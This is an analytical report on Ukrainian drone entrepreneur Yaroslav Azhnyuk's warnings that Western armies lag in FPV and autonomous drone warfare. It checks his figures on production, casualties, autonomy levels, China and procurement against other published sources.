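# Yaroslav Azhnyuk's warnings to Western governments on drones and military AI

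## Who Yaroslav Azhnyuk is and how the drone war works

Yaroslav Azhnyuk is a Ukrainian entrepreneur whose companies make guidance software and thermal cameras for military drones. In talks and interviews, he warns that European and US armed forces are falling behind in drone warfare. He says that hardly any EU or NATO units train with the small armed drones that cause most casualties in Ukraine, and that Western armies plan to be ready in 2027, 2029 or even 2031, by which time today's drones will be obsolete. He told a defence-industry forum in Lviv in August 2025 that "hearing a wake-up call is not the same as waking up", according to the Euromaidan Press article *Ukraine's defense tech leader challenges western strategic assumptions*.

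Azhnyuk also sells the kind of equipment he says the West lacks. His business gives him a view of the front that few outsiders have, but it is also a good reason to check his figures against other published figures where they exist.

### From pet cameras to weapons

Azhnyuk, 37, grew up in Kyiv in a family of academics and studied applied mathematics at the Kyiv Polytechnic. From 2014 to 2020 he lived in San Francisco and built up Petcube, a company he had co-founded. Its cameras let owners watch their pets from a phone, throw them treats and tease them with a laser pointer. Petcube has sold a million of these devices, he said in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

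Azhnyuk landed in Kyiv late on 23 February 2022, a few hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, then drove west for 17 hours with his family. On the day of the invasion, he decided to step down as Petcube's chief executive, according to The New York Times' *He Made a Gadget to Amuse Pets* (2026).

In Latent Space's two-hour podcast interview *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*, Azhnyuk describes a first year of what he calls "odd things" before he turned to weapons. He lobbied members of the US Congress for a lend-lease law to speed arms to Ukraine. The law passed in May 2022 but, he says, did not work as expected. He also helped start Brave1, now the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, and D3, an investment fund that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-founded. By 2023 he had concluded that the war would last and that drones would set off a new arms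 race, because software determines so much of what they can do. An army can improve its whole fleet overnight with an update, which he compares to handing every Roman legionnaire a new helmet at once.

Azhnyuk founded two companies in November 2023, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The Fourth Law, whose name alludes to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, makes autonomy modules, which are small onboard computers with software that takes over part of the pilot's work. Odd Systems makes thermal cameras, which let drones operate at night. Azhnyuk says the two companies will probably merge. They sell components to other Ukrainian manufacturers and complete drones to the armed forces, including interceptors that hunt Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Iran designed and Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. By April 2026, more than 50 Ukrainian military units were using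 the companies' systems, according to the trade site DroneXL.

### The weapon and its share of the casualties

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies by watching the feed from its camera. Most of those at the front carry an explosive charge and make a single flight into the target. Azhnyuk says one costs $400 to $500. His own model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, sells for about $480 on Brave1's online marketplace, a price that Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes as comparable to that of similar drones with no autonomy. He estimates that a standard NATO artillery shell costs about $4,000, though he concedes that the drone has less firepower.

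FPV pilots seldom find their own targets. Reconnaissance drones circle above the front, many of them Mavics, a commercial model from the Chinese company DJI. A Mavic can stay up for about half an hour, so units fly them in rotation. They pass the targets they find to an FPV team and use the same cameras to confirm the hit. Both armies do this, and the ground near the front has become very hard to cross. Ukraine's Drone Line programme of February 2025 aimed to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, according to OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw. The news site WhoWhatWhy reports that any soldier within six miles of the front can expect an enemy drone to detect him.

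Azhnyuk says Ukraine made about 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia perhaps 20% fewer. He gives Ukraine's public target for 2026 as 7 million. *Drones Win Battles, Components Win Wars*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, puts Ukrainian output at between 3,000 and 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million by 2024. This earlier estimate makes Azhnyuk's figure for Ukraine in 2025 plausible, since 4 million would mean slower growth than before, but it doesn't confirm it.

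In Lviv, Azhnyuk attributed 60–70% of Ukrainian casualties to FPV drones. On the podcast eight months later, he attributed 70–80% of all front-line casualties to them. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers only Ukrainian casualties. But outside estimates give similar figures for drones of all kinds, including quadcopters that drop grenades and fly back. The Week's *Death from above* attributes up to 80% of Russian and Ukrainian casualties to drones, and WhoWhatWhy gives 60–80%. If those estimates are right, FPVs alone should account for somewhat less, so Azhnyuk's higher range looks like a figure for all drones applied to FPVs, though the FPV share may also have risen between his two statements. The New York Times's broader claim of "most casualties" on both sides seems safe.

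Casualties include the wounded, so Euromaidan Press misstated Azhnyuk's claim by writing in its report's subheading that FPV drones kill up to 70% of Ukrainian troops.

### Why pilots lose their drones

About 90% of FPV drones crash without hitting a target, according to The New York Times. DroneXL's earlier reporting put the rate nearer 80%, and the site notes that both figures rest on limited battlefield samples. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, was left "a bit disillusioned". Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes his complaint that standard models are "highly susceptible" to jamming.

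Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise. An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and one carrying video back. Losing either can end the flight. An enemy can jam the video long before the drone gets near its target.

The other cause is an obstructed signal, which can occur without any enemy action. Radio links of this kind work best with a clear line between the antenna and the drone. A drone flying high has one, but to hit a vehicle or a trench it must descend, and then a wood, a hill or, at long range, the curve of the Earth gets in the way. Engineers call the blind area a radio shadow. The pilot may lose the picture for the last 20 to 60 metres of the descent, where steering matters most. Azhnyuk says that many hits now happen 30 to 40 kilometres out, and that at such distances the link can start to fail at altitudes of 60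 to 100 metres. His figures fit the geometry. From a height of *h* metres the horizon lies about 3.57 × √*h* kilometres away, which gives 28 kilometres at 60 metres and 36 at 100. A raised antenna extends those distances and rough ground shortens them.

He made the same point less directly in a 2024 interview with the Ukrainian technology site AIN, describing pilots who must "deliver a package" over a forest or a mountain and lose contact on the way.

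One remedy is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, a thin glass thread that unspools behind it as it flies. The thread carries commands and video, so jammers and hills can't block the signal. Russia introduced these drones in 2024, according to a timeline by Euromaidan Press, and Azhnyuk says Ukraine had mostly caught up by early 2026. But by his figures, 20 kilometres of cable adds about three kilograms, which requires a bigger, less agile drone with less room for a payload, and 30 kilometres is probably the practical limit. AI data centres use the same fibre, and he says its price rose from $4 to $32 a kilometre in the first months of 2026. At that price, the cable for a 20-kilometre flight costs $640, more than the drone.

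Azhnyuk's own product, terminal guidance, lets a drone finish its attack even if jamming or a radio shadow cuts its link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone to within about 500 metres of the target, selects the target on the screen and locks on, and the software steers from there. NPR's reporter watched a test in a field outside Kyiv in which the pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

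Simpler systems do something similar by following a patch of pixels, as a camera's autofocus does. The Fourth Law's module, the TFL-1, uses a neural network to recognise the vehicle and trace its outline, Azhnyuk explained in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. At the time, the module added about $70 to a drone's price.

Terminal guidance can't rescue a flight that fails early. A pilot who loses the video ten kilometres short of the target has nothing to lock on to. The TFL-1 has a cruise mode that holds the drone on course, but this only helps if the signal returns. The module also can't find a target for a pilot who has got lost. These gaps are the practical case for letting software handle more of the mission.

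### Five levels of autonomy

Azhnyuk divides that handover into five levels, a scheme that he modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars:

1. Terminal guidance: the software flies the last few hundred metres to a target that the pilot has chosen.
2. Bombing: the operator marks a target, and the software times the release of the bomb, then hands the drone back for the flight home.
3. Target detection and the decision to engage: the software finds a target and decides whether to attack it.
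4. Navigation: the drone finds its own way to the area, without a pilot or satellite positioning.
5. Takeoff and landing: the drone also starts and ends the flight by itself.

The levels follow the order of The Fourth Law's product roadmap, and a higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. The step that troubles critics of autonomous weapons, letting software choose whom to attack, comes at level 3, while levels 4 and 5 concern flying.

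Azhnyuk calls the combination of all five "full autonomy". A soldier with no pilot training marks the enemy's location on a smartphone. The drone takes off, finds the area, identifies a target, bombs it, films the result and comes back. Azhnyuk insists that a human still decides, because a human orders the mission, just as a gunner decides before firing a shell that nobody can recall. He also told LANDEURO, a US Army-linked conference in Wiesbaden, that there will always be a human decision point (Osburn, 2025, in *LANDEURO*). This is true only in a weak sense if the human decides half an hour before the strike and chooses an area instead of a target.

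The first level went into mass production in 2025, and the company launched a bombing module the same year. In July 2025 Azhnyuk expected "singular demos" of full autonomy by December. In April 2026 The New York Times found Odd Systems testing drones that fly a programmed route and strike targets identified from a database. On the podcast that month, he said that full autonomy was "happening as we speak". That is hard to reconcile with the judgement of Ukraine's Arms Monitor that such systems were not yet widely present at the front. He most likely meant trials and early use. By July 2026 *Trench Art* was describing autonomous attack drones "pummeling" Russian supply lines.

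The level of autonomy is one of eight "dimensions" Azhnyuk uses to describe an automated battlefield. Others include the type of aircraft, the conditions (a system that works on a summer day may fail on a winter night) and the command network that has to coordinate tens of thousands of machines. The last is the number of drones. He says an army that has fielded 100 autonomous drones and one that has fielded 100,000 are in "very different ballgames", and much of his disagreement with Western governments is about that difference.

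### Where and when he has said it

Azhnyuk's warnings about drones come from talks and interviews, often paraphrased by reporters, and the round numbers in them vary from one occasion to the next. His newspaper columns are about another subject. In *Why doesn't Ukraine restrict use of the Russian Telegram app?*, he argued in 2023 that the messaging service exposes Ukrainian soldiers and officials to Russian intelligence, and he returned to the theme in a later piece.

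Euromaidan Press reports only that the Lviv talk took place on a Thursday. *Joint Ventures, Joint Defence strategic conference*, a notice from the European defence industry's trade association, ASD, dates the forum to 27–28 August 2025, so the talk was on the 28th. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published its feature *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* in March 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Main subject |
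|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | Interview with AIN | His new companies and the case for autonomy |
| July 2025 | Interview with The Kyiv Independent | Terminal guidance in combat; forecast of full autonomy |
| 17 July 2025 | LANDEURO panel, Wiesbaden | Software spreads faster and more cheaply than hardware |
| 28 August 2025 | "Joint Ventures, Joint Defence" forum, Lviv | Western armies' lack of readiness |
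| 26 March 2026 | Feature in IEEE Spectrum | Ukraine's move towards autonomous drones |
| April 2026 | Profile in The New York Times | His career; the danger of over-regulating military AI |
| 10 April 2026 (published 18 May) | Latent Space podcast | Technology, China and advice to Western governments |
| 29 October 2026 | Interview with NPR | AI-guided drones and their ethics |

In 2024 Azhnyuk talked mainly about his companies and mentioned the West's defences only in passing. A year later, his talk in Lviv was about Western complacency, with Russia as the chief danger. By the April 2026 podcast he was putting as much emphasis on China as on Russia. He estimated that China could build 4 billion FPV drones, compared with Ukraine's 4 million.

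## Are Western forces falling behind?

In his Lviv talk in August 2025, Azhnyuk suggested that the share of Western units that had learned to use FPV drones was zero, or "such a tiny percentage that we need a microscope to see it", according to Euromaidan Press. He also complained that drones change too quickly for Western armies' timetables, which run to 2027, 2029 or 2031.

Azhnyuk is right about the pace of change. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a Hudson Institute memo that draws on French defence ministry documents, estimates that drones need new software every four to six weeks to keep ahead of jamming. A model introduced in August 2025 would need at least 34 updates by August 2029. But Fried adds that the airframes change very little. Because drones become obsolete quickly, governments also have reason not to buy in bulk too early. A government that stockpiled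 them in 2025 would now have many outdated drones. Trained pilots, working factories and engineers who can rewrite the software stay useful for longer.

The dates are hard to check because the published account of the talk doesn't name the armies that set them. It also doesn't make clear whether they apply to drones or to whole forces, and raising a new brigade does take years.

Fried's figures on quantity support Azhnyuk's warnings more than Fried's microscope remark does. In late 2025 the French army had about 5,000 drones, while the armies in Ukraine were using an estimated 10,000 a day. US industry could make about 100,000 a year, while Ukrainian troops were receiving about 200,000 a month.

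### The widening gap

On the Latent Space podcast in April 2026, Azhnyuk said that Ukraine and Russia had spent the past year moving from the drone technology of 2025 to that of 2026, while Europe had gone from "winter of 2022 to spring of 2022". He thought the US had also made less than a year's progress. Taken literally, his comparison puts Europe three years behind at the start of the year and almost four years behind at the end. By Fried's chronology, FPV drones, the weapon he talks about most, became standard in Ukraine only from 2023, so the comparison also puts Europe at a stage before they were standard.

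The comparison isn't based on an index, but there is a plausible reason for the gap to grow. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes Ukrainian units that repair and modify their own drones, with design changes reaching the front in months, weeks or sometimes days. In many Western forces, contracts and technical restrictions stop soldiers from doing this. Zagorodnyuk was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, so he isn't neutral either, but unlike Azhnyuk, he doesn't sell drones.

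Azhnyuk is gloomier about Europe than about the US. He said he came home from some European capitals "pretty depressed", whereas a month in the US had left him excited.

Azhnyuk was exasperated with Poland, which he said had bought "like 100 tanks and four submarines" without having 1,000 people who could fly an FPV drone. He feared a repeat of 1939, when a country proud of its cavalry faced an enemy with aircraft and tanks. His purchase figures were imprecise, as Poland has ordered several hundred tanks since 2022 and chosen a Swedish design for three submarines. There doesn't seem to be a public count of Polish FPV pilots against which to check the figure of 1,000.

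The Polish government's record since then gives him some support. In October 2026 the defence minister announced a "Drone Legion" of volunteers who can already fly drones. He had made the same announcement a year earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szef MON ponownie zapowiada utworzenie Dron Legionu. Konkretów wciąż brak* (2026), but only drone courses for pupils in military-themed school classes followed.

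A shortage of drone pilots can be fixed quickly. Fried puts the basic course at three to four weeks, and Azhnyuk says a pilot needs a couple of months. Even at two months each, a school with 100 places could train 1,000 pilots in under two years. That makes the shortage harder to excuse, but less alarming than a shortage of submarines, which take much longer to build.

Azhnyuk thinks tanks still have value, though he calls it "diminishing". He says that soldiers still need armour, and he expects new kinds of protection to revive tanks. But he prices a tank at about $5 million and says that a dozen FPV drones would destroy an Abrams, the American tank that Poland also operates. If he means a dozen hits, and 80–90% of drones fail, the attack would take 60 to 120 drones and cost $30,000 to $60,000, or roughly 1% of the tank's price. In July 2026, Spider's Web's *Polscy żołnierze uczą się strzelać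 do dronów. Z Abramsa* described a Polish armoured brigade's live-fire tests of ways to defend an Abrams against drones.

### China and the 4 billion drones

Azhnyuk says the West trails China in technology, mass manufacturing, components and rare-earth materials. By technology he mainly means autonomy. As evidence, he says his own firm and Eric Schmidt's companies, all only a few years old, are already among the world's leaders. This suggests the West has few strong companies in autonomy, but it doesn't show how advanced China is, and he admits that outsiders haven't seen Chinese drones in action.

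His argument about the supply chain is stronger. The components he names are motors, which need special magnets, and thermal cameras, which his own company makes. He points out that the rare-earth metals in the magnets occur all over the world, but that the West is short of capacity to refine them. Ukraine has the same weakness. Many of its supply chains start in China, which he says sells directly to Russia but not to Ukraine.

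He builds a scenario from these four layers. China mass-produces battery-powered winged drones that can fly 200 to 300 kilometres inland without a pilot or satellite navigation. It loads them onto cargo ships, barges or tens of thousands of robot submarines, and millions of drones appear off Taiwan or California. He argues that even with a warning, the US couldn't strike first, because tens of thousands of simple factories could be making the parts. The US would need defences in similar numbers and at a similar cost, and he says it has no such technology.

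Azhnyuk puts the number at 4 billion FPV drones but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. At $400–500 each, they would cost $1.6–2 trillion, or 8–10% of China's roughly $20 trillion annual economy. They would need 16 billion motors, four per drone, and building them all within a year would mean finishing 11 million drones a day. Azhnyuk calls the FPV drone the iPhone of warfare, but 4 billion is more than three times the number of smartphones the whole world buys in a normal year, about 1.2 billion.

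Fried describes China as the largest producer of commercial drones, though a reliable public figure for its FPV output is hard to find. China could very probably outbuild everyone else, but 4 billion isn't a credible estimate of what it could make in any one year.

The scenario doesn't depend on that number, though. A million drones at FPV prices would cost $400–500 million. Even if the long-range version cost ten times as much, far more than the "slightly more expensive" that Azhnyuk expects, a million would cost $4–5 billion, which China could easily afford. The difficulty would be getting them across an ocean. Azhnyuk doesn't explain how the ships carrying them would load and sail unnoticed, and his scenario leaves out nuclear weapons, which later in the interview he calls seemingly the only credible deterrent.

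Azhnyuk was more careful in his conclusion than in his arithmetic. When one of the hosts asked whether China was now the supreme conventional military power, he replied that there wasn't enough information to claim that, but "we cannot count it out". He also said that aircraft carriers, long-range missiles and satellites would still matter in such a war. He argued that the side with more manufacturing capacity would win, but later observed that Russia had more than Ukraine and still hadn't won.

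### Hedgehog and Port Shuaiba

In May 2025, more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. The Wall Street Journal reported the results in February 2026. A team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in about half a day and made 30 simulated strikes on other targets. One Estonian participant estimated that the opposing side had put two battalions out of action in a day. The NATO troops had walked about in the open and parked their vehicles without hiding them.

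Hedgehog is the best single piece of evidence for Azhnyuk's case, with some reservations. The Ukrainians had years of combat experience, and troops can correct poor concealment within weeks. Simulated strikes may also overstate the drones' effectiveness, given how many fail in real use. Still, the result was probably not a fluke. Zagorodnyuk writes that regional exercises and war games that year "revealed a shocking lack of preparedness", though he doesn't name them.

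On 1 March 2026, the day after the US war with Iran began, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. TRT World reported that it was a Shahed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said it had got past air defences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon maintained that the site was well prepared, but survivors disagreed. The Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026) quotes one who put its fortification "in the none category".

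Four Democratic senators opened an inquiry. *Kelly, Warren, Blumenthal, and Gillibrand Investigate Hegseth's Failure to Protect Troops*, published by Senator Mark Kelly's office, cites reports that the soldiers received no warning to evacuate and that requests for more protection were turned down. If those reports are right, ordinary precautions might have saved lives regardless of the state of US drone technology.

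Russia had been firing Shaheds at Ukraine since late 2022, so the US had had more than three years to study them. Azhnyuk made this point on the podcast and doubted that the Americans had fully learned the lesson even then. But the attack has little bearing on his complaint about FPV training, because stopping a Shahed takes radar, interceptors and shelters. The attack was also not typical, as the Washington Examiner counted only two Iranian attacks that had killed US troops by early April.

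Zagorodnyuk is more worried about cost. In September 2025, 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO spent far more intercepting them than they cost to build. He argues that an attack by hundreds of drones would be a very different problem.

### Training by late 2026

Azhnyuk's "none" was out of date a year later. ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026) describes Saber Junction, a US Army exercise in Germany that August and September, where about a dozen Ukrainians advised the troops. The Army's training unit there had 1,900 drones. About half of the 173rd Airborne Brigade's clashes with the opposing side began with a drone. The Army was also issuing one-way attack drones to units as small as a company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers.

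Smaller allies were training too. For *US coaches Polish forces in a drone-focused drill*, Toropin (2026) watched Polish special forces set out at night across simulated enemy territory to launch a drone strike. In November, Croatia trained Slovenian soldiers in its first FPV course for foreign troops, according to Militarnyi's *Operating FPV Drones* (2026). The same month, UNN's *Українські військові провели спільні навчання з дронами* (2026) reported that Ukrainians had tested drones with US, British, German and Latvian forces in an exercise called Drone Crucible.

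NATO spent two weeks in October on experiments in Latvia that linked different countries' sensors, command systems and counter-drone weapons. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who runs the alliance's transformation command, told reporters, "It's not a show" (Cazalet, 2026, *Destroying 9 million drones a year*).

Much of this progress was very new. Four and a half years into the war, the Poles became the first NATO ally to attempt the American drill, which US special forces had designed only months earlier. An Army official told ABC News that leaders still had to decide how to organise ground forces for drone warfare, and that doing so would take more than "adding drones to an infantry battalion". The Army had also lost two senior champions of the change. Hegseth removed General Randy George, its top officer, in April, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll left in September.

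Western armies were therefore improving faster than Azhnyuk's comparisons to seasons of 2022 suggest. It is harder to tell whether they were catching up with Ukraine and Russia, because those two were improving too.

### Have drones transformed war?

Even if Western armies lag in drones, Azhnyuk may overstate how much that matters. Fried calls drones a tactical revolution that hasn't changed strategy. They have made the front visible to a depth of 10–20 kilometres and forced tanks into hiding, but neither side has used drones to break through. Territory, industry, alliances and political will still decide wars. Fried calls artillery "the decisive weapon of this war", with drones as its spotters, and estimates that defenders destroy 70–90% of long-range attack drones in flight. Countermeasures often appear within weeks, and lasers or better jamming could one day make aerial drones obsolete.

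The claim about artillery is hard to reconcile with Fried's own estimate that drones cause up to 75% of combat losses. The lack of a breakthrough isn't a convincing objection either, because a weapon that prevents breakthroughs has changed war a great deal. Zagorodnyuk's reply is similar. He agrees that Ukraine still needs armour and artillery but considers this "beside the point", since earlier military revolutions made established ways of fighting fail without abolishing older weapons.

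Azhnyuk has in mind NATO's way of fighting, in which an air force wins control of the sky and the army then moves freely beneath it. In Ukraine, control at high altitude doesn't stop drones that fly tens or hundreds of metres up, and troops who gather for an attack usually take losses before they meet the enemy's ground forces. He says drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force and cause more than 80% of enemy casualties. He admits that Ukraine first turned to drones partly because it lacked aircraft, so it is unclear how far its experience applies to richer forces and other theatres.

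Azhnyuk has taken both sides. He told the podcast that an FPV drone is perhaps "three orders of magnitude" more useful than classic artillery. The tenfold difference in price between a shell and a drone accounts for one of those orders of magnitude, but he offered little to support the other two beyond the drone's versatility and the vulnerability of guns. Later he was much more modest. He said drones aren't the only thing just because they are the "latest, coolest thing". Brigade and corps commanders had explained to him how an operation by a couple of thousand people combines dozens of types of drone with infantry, tanks, aviation, reconnaissance, logistics and psychological operations. He also expects infantry to last "for a while", because a man with a rifle in a dugout can still stop another man from taking the dugout.

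Azhnyuk concedes less on countermeasures. Nets cover the roads up to about 50 kilometres behind the Ukrainian front, and soldiers shoot at drones with shotguns. One Russian soldier shot down seven drones before another hit him, but Azhnyuk thinks an ordinary soldier has little chance.

At LANDEURO, a salesman showed Azhnyuk a laser that cost about $3 million and needed about three seconds for each drone. The same money would buy 6,000 FPV drones, and he doubted that the laser could handle even 600 at once. The comparison is a little unfair, since a laser can fire again the next day and no enemy would use 6,000 drones against one. But it shows that a countermeasure can work well in a demonstration and still be too expensive to protect a long front.

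The two camps disagree more about history than about policy. Fried doubts that drones decide wars, but wants Western armies to mass-produce drones and defences against them, and warns against repeating the mistakes armies made with tanks after the First World War. Azhnyuk would agree with nearly all of that.

### A test of readiness

The two sides argue largely from anecdotes because they have no agreed measure of readiness. Armies could help by publishing simple figures, such as how many pilots in each brigade have flown in the past month, or how many days their drones would last at Ukrainian rates of use. The French army's drones in late 2025 would have lasted half a day if it had faced the whole war's consumption alone. Armies could also report how many weeks a software update takes to reach troops after an enemy changes its jamming.

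However, ministries can meet targets like these on paper, so a better test would be to repeat Hedgehog every year and publish the results. Ukrainian crews would bring the drones they were flying at the front that month. The NATO brigade could use its own drones, jammers, artillery, armour and aircraft, because an exercise without them couldn't address Fried's objection. Umpires would apply hit rates from real combat, then report how much of the brigade was still fighting after three days and whether it had taken its objective. If the brigade succeeded, the sceptics would have good grounds for saying that a well-equipped army can withstand drone attacks, but if it did worse each year, Azhnyuk would be right that the gap is widening.

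## What Azhnyuk wants governments to buy and change

In the Latent Space interview, a host asked Azhnyuk for the US's top three to five priorities, leaving out more funding because everything needs it. He began with learning from Ukraine and reforming procurement, the process by which a government specifies, tests and buys equipment. Elsewhere in the interview, he called for cheap weapons in large numbers, supply chains that don't run through China, and much more money.

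### Learning from the "defense valley"

Azhnyuk calls Ukraine the "defense valley", where he says the future of war has arrived first, as the future of computing did in Silicon Valley. He wants the US to work much more closely with Ukraine's hundreds of specialised companies, its commanders from platoon to brigade, and its government, which sets the rules under which the companies compete.

The main reason to go there is speed. In TWZ's *Critical Weapons Development Lessons From Ukraine Are Not Being Learned*, Deborah Fairlamb, an American investor in Kyiv, passes on figures from a Ukrainian battalion's former head of technology. In 2022 a piece of equipment lasted about seven months before the Russians forced a change. That fell to about four months in 2024, and sometimes to only four to six weeks by early 2025. Fairlamb says foreign firms often turn up with finished products that nobody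 can modify quickly enough. Ukrainian firms develop theirs alongside a combat unit, so faults show up before the ministry buys anything.

Fairlamb's fund invests in such firms, so she also has a financial interest. But *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, also recommends controlled battlefield experiments with allies.

It is less clear that other countries should copy the structure of Ukraine's industry. Azhnyuk counts at least 30 categories of drone, with dozens of companies competing in each. Russia usually picks one to three products per category and scales up their production centrally. He thinks Ukraine is ahead overall, but says Russia led slightly in front-line strike drones until recently. A country could therefore do quite well with a few standard models, which also make training and repairs easier.

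### Drone Dominance and the missing parts

Ukraine's defence ministry can buy a proven product in three to four months, according to Fairlamb. Individual units also have their own budgets and can order directly from an approved list. In the US and other Western countries, she says, start-ups face a "valley of death" of three to five years before they get through procurement, and most can't survive that long without other customers.

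Azhnyuk's favourite American reform is Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to buy large numbers of cheap attack drones. He wants the US to expand it greatly. In each round, called a Gauntlet, military operators fly the drones and the Pentagon orders from the makers of the best ones. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that the 11 winners of the first round received orders for 1,500 to 3,000 drones each, depending on rank, with the promise of more for early delivery.

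The drones are improving. In the first round, only 24% flew 10 kilometres. In the second, about half a year later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Azhnyuk says nobody in Ukraine is interested in a drone that can't fly at least 20 to 25 kilometres.

The quantities are still small compared with Ukraine's. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first round, plans to buy about 60,000 after the second, and wants more than 200,000 by 2027. Ukrainian troops were receiving 200,000 a month in 2025. Azhnyuk's general advice to the US is to "10X the effort". Ten times the programme's 2027 target would be 2 million drones, half of what he says Ukraine made in 2025.

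Deliveries are also late. The first winners were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months. On 25 August 2026, more than five months after the competition, the programme's tracker showed 13,440 of 22,320 drones delivered. (Harper's total for orders is higher and may include later orders.) Only three of the 11 companies had finished. At that rate, 200,000 drones would take more than six years, though factories usually speed up after a first order.

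Roblin thinks the likely cause of the delays is a shortage of parts. US law stops the military from buying drones with key Chinese components, and Western suppliers don't make enough sensors, motors, batteries or chips to replace them. The delays support Azhnyuk, who named thermal cameras and motors when the podcast host asked for choke points other than rare earths. The Pentagon had expected a shortage and designed the orders partly to give component makers a reason to expand.

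Azhnyuk's recommendations conflict. He wants drones that are cheap, numerous and free of Chinese parts, but Ukraine has made its drones cheap and numerous largely by buying Chinese parts. He points out that Ukraine depended little on Chinese supply chains in the first six to twelve months of the war. But RUSI estimates that Ukraine made only 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022, so that period is weak evidence that mass production is possible without Chinese parts. For the next few years, Western governments that want drones without those parts will probably have to pay more or wait longer.

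### Money, mass and a $3 million laser

Azhnyuk wants "far more" talented people working in defence, and more funding for them. He praises Vice-President JD Vance's blunt 2025 speech in Munich because he thinks European voters wouldn't have understood a politer one. That June, every NATO member except Spain agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035. *Reforging the Arsenal of Democracy*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, breaks this down into 3.5% for core military needs and 1.5% for related security.

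The pledge should bring in the money, but it may not encourage governments to buy cheap weapons. Germany's economy is worth about $5 trillion, so its core target would be about $175 billion a year. A million FPV drones at $500 each would use up less than 0.3% of that. A minister trying to reach the target will get there much faster with tanks and warships. Azhnyuk suggested a better measure when he asked Europeans how many FPV drones their countries had produced in the past year, in dev.ua's *How many FPV drones did your country produce last year?*

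He wants governments to think less about aircraft carriers that cost $14 billion and "take forever to build", and more about weapons that they can make in large numbers, upgrade quickly and give to anyone. His example is the $3 million laser that RTX, the American company that makes Patriot air-defence missiles, showed at LANDEURO. The laser would need three seconds to destroy each drone and would have to start again if the drone dodged, so twelve drones, costing $6,000 in all, would take at least 36 seconds.

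The number of drones that arrive together matters more than the number the laser's price would buy. At three seconds each, the laser could destroy 20 a minute. The Australian company EOS advertises the same rate for a much more powerful 100-kilowatt laser that a European NATO member has ordered, according to ArmyInform's *100 kilowatts of fury* (2025). If drones took a minute to cross the laser's range, it couldn't destroy all of a group of 21, which would cost only $10,500. In theory, this supports Azhnyuk's case better than his comparison with 6,000 drones does. But most FPV drones fail before they reach a target, and 21 ordinary ones would need 21 pilots.

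A laser's value depends on what it protects and what other defences cost, as well as on the price of the attacking drones. A $3 million laser would be a bargain if it saved a Patriot battery worth about $1 billion, unless another defence could do so for less. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s Sunray laser burns drones* (2026) puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor at $2,500 and its hit rate against $35,000 Shaheds at 80–90%. For $3 million, an army could buy 1,200 interceptors and expect to destroy about 1,000 Shaheds. The laser would have to destroy about as many to be equally good value, even ignoring running costs.

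Azhnyuk grants that a laser might suit a stadium in a peaceful country, where it would face a couple of drones, although he would prefer a net so that nothing falls on the crowd. When a host suggested a 100-kilowatt laser, Azhnyuk said it would be worse because it would be heavier, more expensive and harder to replace. He wants a weaker laser that does the same job. Ukraine is trying to build a cheap laser. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine races to build Sunray air defense laser* gives an expected price of a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, the laser would cost as much as 600 FPV drones.

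### Rheinmetall's case for heavy weapons

Armin Papperger, the chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, dismisses the idea that cheap drones will displace tanks and artillery. In an interview that The Atlantic published on 27 March 2026, he compared Ukraine's drone-making to playing with Lego and said its producers were housewives with 3D printers in their kitchens. Within 48 hours, Rheinmetall distanced itself from his remarks and called Ukraine's "innovative strength" an inspiration, according to Defense News' *Ukrainian housewives and Skyranger delays* (2026). President Zelensky replied that if every Ukrainian housewife could make drones, every one of them could run Rheinmetall, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine hits back against arms maker CEO’s ‘housewives’ drones comments* (2026).

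Papperger had a better argument than the insult suggests. Ukrainian companies do assemble their drones mostly from imported parts. Even Fairlamb, who admires them, describes small workshops all over the country 3D-printing FPV frames, though large factories also make drones. Papperger argues that an army needs tanks to break through enemy lines and artillery to protect the tanks. Drones haven't produced a breakthrough in Ukraine. In October 2025 he called the idea that future wars would be fought exclusively with drones "nonsense", and Azhnyuk doesn't believe it either. Rheinmetall also makes weapons that shoot drones down. Azhnyuk says its Skynex gun has a reputation as an "okay weapon", though the shots are expensive.

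But a weapon doesn't have to be original to be worth buying. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* supports Papperger's view that artillery remains useful, but finds that expensive Western systems often perform worse than cheaper Ukrainian ones.

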